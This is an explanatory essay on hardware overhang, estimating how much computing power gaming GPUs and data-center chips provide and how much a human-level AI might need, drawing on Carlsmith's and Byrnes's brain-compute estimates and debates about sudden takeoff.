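# Hardware overhang: could a new algorithm bring advanced AI to consumer GPUs all at once?

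## What hardware overhang means and how a sudden jump could follow

A hardware overhang is a situation in which existing computers could support much more capable artificial intelligence than they now run, if someone found a better algorithm. It is also called a computing overhang or compute overhang. An AI system's abilities depend both on how much computation it gets and on how well its algorithm uses that computation. Chips take years to design and chip factories take years to build, but an algorithm can spread as fast as a file. If the algorithm is the missing piece, existing machines could run it as soon as it becomes available.

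The most dramatic form of the worry concerns consumer GPUs, the graphics cards people buy for gaming PCs, such as Nvidia's RTX 4090 or RTX 5090. A GPU does many simple calculations at once, which suits both games and neural networks. If a discovery let one such card run, or even train, an AI as capable as a person, no one would have to build a new data center before using the discovery, and AI capability might leap within weeks. The period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it is called takeoff, and a takeoff that lasts months or less is called sharp.

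### The overhang as a ratio

Computation is measured in FLOP, and one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. A chip's speed in FLOP/s is the number of these operations it does per second. A good gaming card reaches somewhat more than 10¹⁴ (a hundred trillion) FLOP/s on the arithmetic that neural networks use.

AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang*, a reference page from a group that studies AI forecasting, defines the term as a state of affairs in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems exists by the time the software does. "Many" invites a number, and a ratio supplies one:

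overhang = computation available ÷ computation the new algorithm needs

When both quantities are in FLOP/s, the result is the number of copies the world's hardware could run at once. If the result is below one, nobody can run a single copy.

Imagine a world with a million gaming cards of 10¹⁴ FLOP/s each, so 10²⁰ FLOP/s in all. The best known algorithm needs 10²¹ FLOP/s to run one AI that works as well as a person. The ratio is 0.1, and even if every owner lent out their card the cards together would fall short. Overnight, someone publishes an algorithm that does the same work 1,000 times more cheaply. One AI now needs 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, the ratio is 100, and a hundred AIs can be running by morning, each spread over 10,000 cards. Nobody has built a chip. From other starting points the same 1,000-fold gain has quite different effects:

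| One AI needs, before | Ratio before | Ratio after | Overnight change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | A thousand AIs become a million, one per card |
| 10²¹ FLOP/s | 0.1 | 100 | None becomes a hundred |
| 10²⁴ FLOP/s | 0.0001 | 0.1 | None, and still none |

A large algorithmic gain, then, does not guarantee a jump. It depends on where the ratio stood beforehand.

The slide deck *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* describes the same trade in terms of "effective compute", the amount of computation multiplied by the quality of the algorithms. On that measure, a 1,000-fold better algorithm is equivalent to 1,000 times as many chips. The essay *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) puts the doubling time of the world's AI computing capacity at seven months. A factor of 1,000 is about ten doublings, so the toy discovery would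 raise effective compute overnight by as much as nearly six years of chip growth at that rate.

### Training, running and the parts of a chip

Training is the long computation that produces a model, and the total FLOP it takes is the training compute. Inference is running the finished model to get answers or actions from it. The parameters are the learned numbers that make up the model. Today's large language models generate text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. As a rule of thumb, inference on these models takes about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token generated, and training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter for each token of training text.

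The machines that trained a model can therefore generate three times as many tokens as they trained it on in the same time. Suppose a model is trained for 100 days on 15 trillion tokens. In the next 100 days, the same machines could generate 45 trillion tokens, or about 5 million a second, which is enough for half a million copies each writing ten tokens a second. *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang*, a forum post from April 2024, estimates that the number of copies would be in the millions for a human-level language model. A reader's comment on AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* gives a rougher guess that OpenAI's GPT-4 needed about 10,000 GPUs to train and needs about 8 to run. So when a model takes a very large amount of computing power to train, the same hardware can then run many copies of it, which creates an overhang even without a new algorithm.

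Besides doing arithmetic, a chip running a model has to hold the model's parameters in memory and read them again for every token. Its speed is therefore also limited by its memory bandwidth, the number of bytes it can read per second. An RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes of memory and reads about 1,000 gigabytes a second. A model with 12 billion parameters, at two bytes each, would fill that memory. The card can read through the model about 42 times a second, so a single user gets at most about 42 tokens a second, and producing them uses less than one percent of the card's arithmetic capacity. A forecast based only on FLOP would overstate the speed of that one copy more than a hundredfold. Quantization, which means storing the parameters with fewer bits, reduces both the memory the model needs and the time the card takes to read it.

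Memory and links are also much of what separates a gaming card from a data-center chip. Nvidia's H100 does about six times the arithmetic of an RTX 4090, but it also has 80 gigabytes of memory, reads it more than three times as fast, and exchanges data with neighboring chips at up to 900 gigabytes a second, against roughly 64 through an RTX 4090's slot in a PC. (Forecasters often count mixed hardware in H100-equivalents, units of one H100's capacity.)

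Price comparisons between gaming and data-center GPUs can mislead. In 2020, Jones's *Are we in an AI overhang?* compared a $1,000 gaming card, the RTX 2080 Ti, with Nvidia's $10,000 V100 and found computation about forty times cheaper on the gaming card. But Jones counted the special matrix circuits on the gaming card and left them out for the V100. Counting them on both reduces the gap to about tenfold, all of it due to the difference in the cards' prices. Jones suspected that other bottlenecks kept anyone from reaching the cheaper figure.

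### Where the idea came from

The phrase "hardware overhang" was in use by October 2010. That month Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, examined a popular forecast in which cheap chips match the brain by about 2040 and human-level AI follows within a few decades. Sandberg's blog post *Why early singularities are softer* (2010) summarizes their reply, which depends on whether hardware or insight is scarce.

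If hardware is the bottleneck, the first human-level AI will use nearly all the computing power its makers can afford. They will have little left to run more copies, and further growth will have to wait for more chips. If the bottleneck is instead knowing how to write the software, chips will keep improving for years after they could have run a human-level AI. When the software arrives, its makers can immediately run many copies, or faster or larger versions. Sandberg concluded that optimists about software should expect an early and fairly gradual takeoff, that pessimists should expect a late and very sharp one, and that a late but smooth takeoff looked hard to defend.

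Sandberg pointed out that hardware had grown a billionfold since 1970 without making machines comparably more intelligent, which suggested that insight was the scarce input. That evidence is weaker now, because language models have since improved largely by being trained with far more computation. The present is therefore closer to Sandberg's gradual case, at least for language models.

Salamon (2011) argued that if software is the bottleneck, the hardware available when it arrives may be able to run AIs that think far faster than people do. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon brought the argument to a wider audience in a 2012 survey, *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*, under the name "computing overhang". They stressed that AIs could be copied across the available machines and soon outnumber people.

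*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) shifted the focus from idle chips to the speed of reinvestment. In Yudkowsky's picture of a fast takeoff, an AI makes large gains by using its existing computing power more efficiently or by renting more, without waiting for new chip factories. Yudkowsky argued that an investment that returns 1.001-fold every hour is far better than one that returns 100-fold in a year. Compounded over the 8,760 hours in a year, the hourly return comes to more than 6,000-fold. Yudkowsky also considered a case that is awkward for the overhang idea, in which the first advanced AI already uses a large share of the world's computers. Yudkowsky could not rule this out, but noted that an AI with poor algorithms and a great deal of hardware has even more to gain from better algorithms.

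Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) discusses hardware overhang as part of a general account of takeoff, in which progress equals the effort applied divided by "recalcitrance", the problem's resistance to that effort. According to *Superintelligence 6*, the notes of an online reading group on the book, Bostrom argued that recalcitrance could be very low if one last key insight arrived when much else was ready, and that a project might then grow by orders of magnitude just by buying hardware.

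An early objection came from a member of the reading group, who asked why a project would reach human level without already using a lot of hardware, if hardware is cheap and can partly make up for bad software. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* makes the same objection in economic terms, arguing that Bostrom's scenario requires researchers to pass up profit for years and then scale up just when they have nothing left to develop. One commenter in the reading group replied that the right algorithm might be so unlike the "lots of hardware" approach that it does not work at all until suddenly it does. But, as the commenter conceded, someone would then have to explain why it starts working so suddenly, and the overhang cannot explain that.

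### Other things people call an overhang

By the 2020s, researchers were using "overhang" in several different senses, according to *Taboo “compute overhang”*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The post recommends defining the term each time or dropping it. Its own proposed definition is the extent to which developers could quickly scale up the largest training runs.

Jones had a similar sense in mind, in which the missing ingredient is money. The computation to train OpenAI's language model GPT-3 cost roughly $5 million. Google, Amazon and Microsoft together spent around $100 billion a year on research and equipment, so their executives could have chosen to fund a billion-dollar project 100 times GPT-3's size without waiting for a new algorithm.

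A third sense of overhang concerns policy. *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (Heninger, 2023) describes the fear that chips would keep improving during a ban on AI progress, so that developers could train far larger models as soon as the ban ended.

The distinction matters because one of these overhangs can shrink while another grows. By 2026 companies were spending so heavily that demand for AI chips exceeded supply and rents for four-year-old H100s were rising, according to *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*. This spending shrank the overhang of unspent money, but every chip the companies bought added to the hardware that a better algorithm could use, because owners can switch a busy chip to new software as easily as an idle one. A chip shortage is therefore not evidence against an algorithmic overhang, which is the kind that matters for a sudden jump on gaming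 cards.

*Taboo "compute overhang"* also contains an objection to the algorithmic sense of the term. With arbitrarily good methods, people could train human-level AI on very little hardware, so the claim that enough hardware exists is almost trivially true and tells us nothing useful. A commenter answered that the useful question is how likely researchers are to find such methods, and in particular whether one or a few easy insights would greatly reduce the compute that human-level AI needs. That seems right, so the denominator of the ratio has to be the compute needed by an algorithm that someone might realistically discover within the forecast period, and the ratio has to come with the probability of that discovery.

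### Two kinds of discovery

One candidate is a much cheaper form of today's language models. Engineers already work toward this with quantization and with distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* says the major American labs are cutting the cost of a given level of capability about tenfold a year. At that pace a 1,000-fold reduction takes three years, so the toy example is unusual because the whole reduction happens overnight. A cheaper language model would also start with abilities already seen in larger ones, so the immediate change would be where it runs and how many people control it. The big labs could still apply the same trick in their data centers and move further ahead. Nor would chips necessarily sit idle, since Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* observes that greater efficiency makes new uses worth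 paying for and so adds to demand.

The other candidate is a new paradigm, a learning algorithm different in kind from today's large language models. Steven Byrnes, who studies brain-like AI, argues that one gaming GPU would be enough for it. The objection about money left on the table is weaker here, because nobody can scale up a method that hasn't been discovered, but it applies again once the method shows promise. If weak early versions do something impressive, investors will spend heavily on hardware while the method is still immature, and capabilities will rise over the years of development. A sharp jump requires either that early versions look unpromising until very late, or that the method gets from its first success to human level before investors can react.

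For either candidate, the claim that the AI could run on consumer cards is much weaker than the claim that it could be trained on them. If training in the toy world takes 10²⁶ FLOP, 100,000 cards would need 116 days. If training also took 1,000 times less compute, 100 cards could do it in the same 116 days, ignoring delays in moving data between them. A single card would still need 32 years.

If people can run the model at home but only large companies can train it, those companies and the governments that regulate them still decide whether it exists. They lose that control once a company releases an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run, or once someone steals the parameters. If people can also train the model at home, alone or through decentralized training (training one model on machines in many places connected by ordinary internet links), anyone who understands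 the algorithm can make their own.

Rented GPUs are an option between a home computer and a frontier lab's data centers. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* reports that customers of cloud companies can rent hundreds or low thousands of GPUs for weeks or months, at a cost of up to tens of millions of dollars. That buys around 10²⁴ FLOP, the same order of magnitude as the training of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. If a small company had an algorithm that needed no more compute than this, renting would usually be easier than recruiting thousands of gamers to share their GPUs.

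### The questions in order

A forecast of a sudden jump has to start with how much compute advanced AI needs under current algorithms and how much consumer GPUs provide. The difference is the gap a new algorithm must close, and past algorithmic gains show how many years of ordinary progress it would take to close it. The forecast then has to consider memory and networking, since either can rule out a scenario that seemed feasible based on FLOP alone.

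1. How much hardware exists, and how much of it could its owners turn to AI quickly?
2. How much computation does human-level AI need, to run and to train?
3. How far have better algorithms already cut the computation that a given ability requires?
4. How likely is a single discovery to supply the rest, when progress could also come as a long run of small improvements?
5. Would the resulting model fit in a gaming card's memory and run there at a useful speed?
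6. Could many such cards, joined over the internet, train it?
7. Once it worked, how fast would capability rise, and what would slow it down?

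## Counting the hardware that already exists

The numerator of the overhang ratio is the computing power people already own. Most of it is in gaming PCs or in data centers full of AI chips. Nobody keeps a register of these machines, so forecasters estimate the total from sales figures.

### Gaming cards in use

The total computing power of gaming GPUs in use is roughly the number of cards people buy each year, times the number of years a card stays in use, times the speed of the average card.

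The best sales figures come from Jon Peddie Research, a market research firm that counts "add-in boards", the plug-in graphics cards of desktop PCs. It counted 8.1 million in the third quarter of 2024 (Jon Peddie Research, *PC Graphics Add-in Board Shipments Down in 3Q24*, 2024), 12.0 million in the third quarter of 2025 (Peddie, *Global add-in board market*, 2025) and 12.5 million in the second quarter of 2026 (Peddie, *Q2’26 PC graphics AIB shipments increased 10% from last quarter*). Ten million a quarter, or 40 million a year, is a fair average for the period.

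The total should exclude old cards that are no longer in use. Manufacturers sold more than 2.1 billion graphics cards between 2000 and mid-2023, according to a Jon Peddie release on the hardware site TechPowerUp, but most of those are no longer in use. Evidence on how long a card lasts is poor. AI Impacts' *How much computing capacity exists in GPUs and TPUs in Q1 2023?* (2023) found anecdotes of cards lasting five years under heavy use and seven or more under moderate use, and one study of a supercomputer whose GPUs lasted about three years. If cards last five years and 40 million are sold each year, 200 million are in use.

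Jon Peddie's firm also forecasts the installed base. Its forecasts are of the same order of magnitude, but they have changed a lot. In December 2024 it expected 119 million cards at the end of 2028. A year later it expected 152 million at the end of 2029, and by mid-2026 it expected 193 million at the end of 2030.

The usual source for the speed of the average card is the Steam Hardware Survey, a monthly sample of PCs belonging to users of Valve's game store. The most common card in July 2026 was the RTX 3060, a mid-range model from 2021, but only 3.71 percent of users had one, according to PCGamesN's *16GB VRAM now Steam's most common spec*. The table uses Nvidia's specifications to compare the RTX 3060 with two top gaming cards and a data-center chip, with speeds in trillions of FLOP/s. The 16-bit column gives speeds for the matrix arithmetic that neural networks use, with the chip adding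 up the results at 32 bits.

| Chip | 32-bit speed | 16-bit matrix speed | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3060 | 13 | 25 | 12 GB | 360 GB/s | $329 at launch |
| RTX 4090 | 83 | 165 | 24 GB | 1,008 GB/s | $1,599 at launch |
| RTX 5090 | 105 | 210 | 32 GB | 1,792 GB/s | $1,999 at launch |
| H100 | 67 | 989 | 80 GB | 3,350 GB/s | about $25,000 |

The H100 price comes from a table of chip sales by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. At these prices, an RTX 4090 provides about 2.6 times as much 16-bit arithmetic per dollar as an H100. That is a much smaller gap than the tenfold one of 2020.

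Estimating the total computing power of consumer GPUs requires their mean speed, which is well above the speed of the most common card because a few cards are much faster. One RTX 5090, for example, is about as fast as eight RTX 3060s. Most of the popular cards on Steam run at between about 18 trillion FLOP/s (the RTX 3050) and 62 trillion (the RTX 5070). A mean of 40 trillion is a reasonable guess, though it could easily be off by half.

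| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards bought per year | 40 million | 40 million | 40 million |
| Years in use | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Cards in use | 120 million | 200 million | 240 million |
| Mean 16-bit speed (FLOP/s) | 2.5 × 10¹³ | 4 × 10¹³ | 6 × 10¹³ |
| Total (FLOP/s) | 3 × 10²¹ | 8 × 10²¹ | 1.4 × 10²² |

The biggest omission is the many gaming laptops, which are left out because their graphics chips are not add-in boards. The laptop version of the RTX 4060 topped the Steam list in November 2025 with 4.44 percent, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5070 Is Now More Popular Than RTX 4070*. If laptops together had as much computing power as desktops, the central total would rise to 1.6 × 10²² FLOP/s.

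AI Impacts made a separate estimate in April 2023, based on spending. It took consulting firms' estimates of worldwide spending on GPUs in each year, multiplied them by the FLOP/s a dollar bought that year, and removed old chips by assuming that a GPU lasts six years on average. This gave a total of 3.95 × 10²¹ FLOP/s at 32-bit precision for all the world's GPUs. AI Impacts also calculated a low estimate of 1.40 × 10²¹, assuming three-year lifetimes and the price-performance of machine-learning GPUs, and a high estimate of 7.71 × 10²¹, assuming that every GPU sold since 2010 still works.

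At 32 bits, the gaming cards in the table above run at about half their 16-bit speed, so the central estimate for 2026 becomes 4 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, almost exactly AI Impacts' number. The match is partly luck, because AI Impacts counted every kind of GPU, including data-center chips and probably the graphics circuits built into ordinary processors, and did so three years earlier. Still, the match suggests that the order of magnitude is right.

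In the July 2026 Steam survey, 25.9 percent of users had 16 gigabytes of graphics memory and 25.3 percent had 8. Eight months earlier, the 16-gigabyte share was 8.1 percent. New purchases can't explain the whole rise. An 18-point increase across 200 million cards is 36 million cards, and manufacturers sold only about 30 million desktop cards of all memory sizes in those months. Part of the rise is probably a correction, since Valve had admitted misreporting the memory of some cards, as NewMaxx (2026) noted in February in *Valve owns up to inaccurate Steam hardware survey findings*. Projections of home memory growth based on the survey should start after that month.

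### Data-center chips

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts the AI chips that Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei have sold and converts them to H100-equivalents. For each type of chip, it divides the peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's and multiplies by the number of chips. Most of its estimates could be wrong by a factor of about 1.5 either way. The total includes retired chips, but they hardly affect it because most of the stock is less than two years old.

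In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put total AI chip sales at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. In May, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) included the last quarter of 2025 and raised the total to about 20 million by the end of that year. Some of those chips were not yet installed. About 16 million were running if installation takes three months, or about 12 million if it takes six.

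Revisions can be large for a single product. In March 2026, after Amazon disclosed sales volumes, Epoch AI cut its count of Amazon's Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million, according to its *Changelog*. Each Trainium2 has about two-thirds the computing power of an H100, so the cut removed roughly 700,000 H100-equivalents, or about 4 percent of the world total.

The total computing capacity of AI chips grew about 3.3-fold a year from 2022, but growth has since slowed somewhat. Epoch AI found that the capacity sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023. Its *AI chips* page for November 2026 shows total capacity growing 2.6-fold over a year.

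According to Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*, Nvidia sold 2.96 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025, 65.5 percent of the industry total. The whole industry therefore sold about 4.5 million. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, or about 26 percent a quarter, the next three quarters would bring 5.7, 7.1 and 9.0 million. Adding these to the 20 million gives about 42 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of September 2026.

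Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, wrote that about 60 of the largest sites hold about 12 million H100-equivalents, or 27 percent of the world's deployed AI compute. That implies a world total of about 44 million, similar to the previous estimate. But some of the 60 sites were still under construction, so the figure may be higher than what was operating in July.

### Which stock is larger

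At 16-bit precision, 42 million H100-equivalents provide about 4.2 × 10²² FLOP/s, five times the central estimate for desktop gaming cards. If installation takes six months, the data-center chips already running provide about 2.5 × 10²² FLOP/s, still well above the high estimate of 1.4 × 10²² for gaming cards. Counting laptops at the generous rate above would still leave data centers ahead by more than two to one.

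This lead is recent. In early 2023, Nvidia's data-center chips totaled only about 10²¹ FLOP/s, according to Epoch AI's historical data, and gaming cards were far ahead. The two totals were roughly equal at the end of 2024, when there were about 7 million H100-equivalents. Gaming cards' share of the combined total has since fallen from about half to about a sixth and is still falling. If the extrapolation is right, the AI chips sold in the third quarter of 2026 alone could have slightly more computing power than all the world's desktop gaming cards.

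If someone found an algorithm that ran equally well on any chip, about five-sixths of the new capability would go to data center owners. Gaming cards would add little to the world total, but they matter to the overhang argument because so many people own them. The claim that one card is enough for advanced AI depends on the speed and memory of a single card.

### The 2026 memory shortage

Data centers and gaming cards compete for memory chips, which were in short supply in 2026. Early in the year, Peddie expected the market for PCs and graphics cards to shrink by almost 10 percent, according to the trade site I-Connect007. But graphics card sales in the second quarter were 6.6 percent higher than a year before, while sales of desktop processors fell by a third.

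Club386's *Steam Hardware Survey shows 16GB VRAM GPUs and eight-core CPUs* reported that the shortage did raise prices, mostly for cards with more than 8 gigabytes of memory. Peddie suggests that people hurried to buy before prices rose further. If so, some of the sales were brought forward from later quarters, and a slump may follow. But even if sales halved for a whole year, the stock would be only 10 percent smaller than it would otherwise have been.

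### Errors that distort the count

A chip has a different speed for each number format, and many bad comparisons come from mixing them. In a like-for-like comparison, Nvidia's RTX 5090 is about a fifth as fast as its H100. But Nvidia advertises the 5090 at 3,352 trillion "AI" operations per second, more than three times the H100's 989 trillion, because the 5090's figure is for 4-bit arithmetic and the H100's is for 16-bit. Even at 16 bits, Nvidia publishes two speeds for its gaming cards. The RTX 4090 reaches 330 trillion FLOP/s if it also adds up its results at 16 bits, and half that if it adds them up at 32, as training usually requires.

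AI Impacts also mixed formats when it added the 16-bit speeds of Google's TPUs to the 32-bit speeds of GPUs. It reasoned that the two formats cover the same range of numbers, which is true but irrelevant to speed. An H100 is about 15 times faster at 16 bits than at 32. The error barely affected the total, because TPUs made up less than 1 percent of it.

The RTX 5090's advertised figure also counts "sparse" operations. Recent Nvidia chips can skip half the work when at least two of every four neighboring parameters are zero, so Nvidia doubles the quoted speed. Few models meet that condition. The H100's 8-bit speed is 1,979 trillion FLOP/s without sparsity and 3,958 trillion with it. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* uses the lower figure. Multiplying 42 million H100-equivalents by the higher one would give four times the 16-bit total above.

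All these speeds are also peak speeds. In December 2024, AI Impacts added a note to its page saying that its figures were probably maximum performance, not typical performance. A well-tuned training run gets perhaps a third to a half of the peak. Slow memory and links hold gaming cards back more than data-center chips, so comparing peaks overstates the gaming cards' relative performance. Peak figures can also understate progress. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year when raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

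Finally, existing hardware is not always available to use. Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of data-center AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count. Each could decide on its own to move a large block of chips to a new algorithm, though this would displace the work those chips were already doing. The 200 million gaming cards have millions of owners, who would each have to agree, leave the PC on and pay for the electricity. At 170 watts apiece, the rating of an RTX 3060, the cards would together draw 34 gigawatts.

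If one owner in a hundred lent a card for eight hours a day, as people do in volunteer computing projects, about 670,000 cards would be running on average. Their combined peak would be 2.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, equal to about 27,000 H100s. Anthropic rents more than ten times that from xAI at a single site, the Colossus 1 data center in Memphis. Matching that site would take about one in nine of the world's desktop gamers, participating every day.

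## Estimating the computation human-level AI needs

The denominator of the overhang ratio is the computation that one human-level AI needs. Nobody can measure this because nobody has the algorithm, so forecasters use the human brain as a substitute. If some number of FLOP/s is enough to reproduce a brain's work, it is also enough for human-level AI, given the right software. The brain therefore gives an upper bound on what the best algorithms need, and they might need much less. The first algorithm that works could still need more.

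Carlsmith (2020) made the most thorough attempt at an estimate in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulting more than 30 experts for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). A shorter summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, compares the method to planning a brick bridge when the only known bridge is steel. By working out how many bricks would do the work of the steel, the builder might learn that 100,000 bricks are enough, but not the minimum needed.

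### Counting signals in the brain

The brain has roughly 10¹¹ neurons, cells that signal to each other with electrical pulses called spikes. A spike passes from one neuron to the next through a connection called a synapse. Carlsmith's main method counts these events and assigns each one a cost in arithmetic:

FLOP/s = synapses × spikes per second × FLOP per spike at each synapse

Carlsmith puts the number of synapses at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ and the average firing rate at 0.1 to 1 spike per second. Simple models, in which a spike adds a fixed amount to the receiving neuron's total, need one FLOP per spike. Carlsmith allows up to 100 FLOPs per spike in case real synapses are more complicated. Multiplying the low values gives 10¹³ FLOP/s, and multiplying the high values gives 10¹⁷.

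Carlsmith also allows between 100 and a million FLOP/s per neuron for computing whether it fires. For 10¹¹ neurons, the total is again between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. The top of that range would be enough to run a detailed electrical model of each cell, which Carlsmith expects many computational neuroscientists to consider unnecessary. Carlsmith thinks learning and slower chemical signals probably fit within the same range, but some of the experts disagreed about learning.

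Carlsmith concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough to match the brain, with less than a 10 percent chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is needed.

As a check, Carlsmith looked at vision, which computers can already partly imitate. The image-recognition network EfficientNet-B2 uses about 10⁹ FLOP to classify one picture. People can recognize about ten pictures a second, so matching their speed takes 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. Carlsmith guessed that fully human-level recognition would take 100 times more computation, and that the brain does this task with about 1 percent of the visual cortex, or 0.01 to 0.1 percent of the whole brain. Scaling up to the whole brain gives 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. This agrees with the main method, but Carlsmith describes the two guesses as "very made-up".

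Estimates based on neural networks that predict the retina's output are higher, at 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s for the whole brain. Carlsmith gives these estimates little weight, partly because the networks may do far more arithmetic than the retina's function requires. Physics suggests a ceiling of about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, the most an ideal computer could do using ordinary FLOP on the brain's 20 watts. This is not a strict limit, because the brain need not work by operations that resemble FLOP. Carlsmith also warns that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned toward low estimates.

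### From the brain to one gaming card

Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, takes Carlsmith's formula and lowers all three terms.

- **Synapses.** Byrnes uses 10¹⁴. The higher figure comes from an unexplained number in a neuroscientist's talk, and from a calculation that gave every neuron as many synapses as the well-connected pyramidal cells of the cortex.
- **Spikes.** Byrnes reads the evidence as favoring 0.1 spikes per second over 1, because the fast-firing cells are small and have few synapses.
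- **FLOP per spike.** Byrnes uses 1, citing a model in which a neuron's branches perform little more than logical ANDs and ORs.

| | Carlsmith, low | Carlsmith, high | Byrnes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁴ |
| Spikes per second | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 to 1 |
| FLOP per spike | 1 | 100 | 1 |
| Total FLOP/s | 10¹³ | 10¹⁷ | 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ |

The top of Byrnes's range is about the peak speed of an RTX 4090, which is 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s at 32-bit precision and twice that at 16-bit.

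Byrnes regards 10¹⁴ as very conservative because it leaves out the computation that could be saved by a programmer who understood the brain's learning algorithm and wrote it directly for a chip. Copying the brain neuron by neuron is like multiplying two numbers on a laptop by simulating every transistor of a pocket calculator, which takes vastly more work than multiplying them directly. Byrnes guesses that writing the algorithm directly would cut the computation by a factor of perhaps 100, and offers no justification for that number, but later added an illustration from video games. A near-perfect imitation of the Super Nintendo, a 3-megahertz console from 1990, had trouble running at full speed on a 3-gigahertz PC, while rougher imitations ran the same games well on 25-megahertz PCs, a 120-fold difference in clock speed. Byrnes also expects smaller savings from leaving out functions such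 as smell, and an uncertain further gain because evolution never optimized the brain for science.

Byrnes gives a 75 percent chance that one gaming PC with an RTX 4090 could run a human-level AI at human speed. The chance rises to 85 percent for a top gaming PC on sale in 2033 running the AI at a fifth of human speed or faster. "Human-level" here means able to do original science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann. Byrnes assumes that researchers have known how to build such an AI for about three years and have spent that time making it efficient. The 75 percent therefore doesn't factor in the chance that researchers make this discovery, and it doesn't apply to the first working version.

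If the estimate is too low by a factor of 1,000 or more, Byrnes thinks the most likely reason is that researchers will miss some principle that makes the brain efficient and make up for it with scale. The estimate also depends heavily on how many FLOP a spike takes. At 10 FLOP per spike, which is well within Carlsmith's range, the top of Byrnes's range becomes 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and the AI needs at least six RTX 4090s instead of one.

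### How much memory a mind needs

A computer can meet an estimate in FLOP/s and still lack the memory or memory bandwidth to run human-level AI. Carlsmith assumes that both are sufficient, while Byrnes estimates them separately.

Byrnes estimates that the human cortex stores about 10 gigabytes of information. The estimate starts from GPT-3, whose 175 billion parameters engineers could probably compress to about 100 gigabytes. Byrnes guesses that GPT-3 holds 100 times more knowledge of the kind found in text than any person does, so one person's knowledge of that kind would take about 1 gigabyte. Perhaps a tenth of the cortex stores it, which gives 10 gigabytes for the whole cortex. As a check, someone who permanently stored 100 bits every second for 25 years would also end up with about 10 gigabytes.

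Ten gigabytes would fit on an RTX 4090, which has 24 gigabytes of memory, and the card could read those ten gigabytes 100 times a second. They would not fit on the 8-gigabyte cards that a quarter of Steam users had in July 2026.

In June 2024 Byrnes raised the estimate to 100 gigabytes after a reader pointed to Kim Peek, an American who reportedly knew at least 9,000 books almost word for word. The text of those books alone would take about 3 gigabytes when compressed, and Peek had also memorized phone books, which compress badly.

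At 100 gigabytes, the AI would need five RTX 4090s or four RTX 5090s. Quantization would not help, because Byrnes's estimate is for the size after compression. With one RTX 4090, the PC's main memory could hold the other 76 gigabytes, but the card's slot carries only about 32 gigabytes a second in each direction, so reading all 100 gigabytes would take more than two seconds instead of a hundredth of a second.

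Byrnes nevertheless kept the 75 percent figure. People often need a hint before they recall something, which suggests that a single thought uses only a few memories while most stay inactive. An AI that worked the same way could leave most of its knowledge in main memory and fetch what it needed. That is plausible, but the single-card claim then depends on a feature of an algorithm that nobody has seen.

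Jacob Cannell, who writes about neuroscience and GPU programming, thinks Byrnes should measure memory rather than arithmetic. According to Byrnes, Cannell estimates that training would take around 1,000 GPUs to have enough memory, even if one GPU could do the arithmetic. That number makes sense if each synapse must be stored separately. At one byte each, 10¹⁴ synapses take 100 terabytes, which would fill the memory of about 1,250 H100s or 4,200 RTX 4090s.

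Chips also fetch data much more slowly than they calculate. A commenter on Byrnes's post argued that a chip running one brain-sized network needs about one byte from memory for every FLOP. At 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, that is 10¹⁴ bytes a second. An RTX 4090 can read only 10¹², so the network would need 100 cards. The commenter added that a GPU reaches its advertised speed only on dense blocks of numbers. The brain's connections are sparse, and filling in the gaps with zeros would raise the computation required to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

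Byrnes and these critics disagree about why the brain has so many synapses. The commenter thinks that the brain spreads its knowledge across many synapses because compact storage would require more computation each time the knowledge was used. Byrnes replies that the brain should then get more thinking out of each FLOP than GPT-3 does. He estimates that it gets about ten times less, because the language areas use 3 × 10¹² FLOP in the 0.3 seconds a thought takes, while GPT-3 uses 3 × 10¹¹ for a comparable step. The commenter estimated that GPT-3 uses closer to 8 × 10¹¹ and called the two roughly equal, given the uncertainty.

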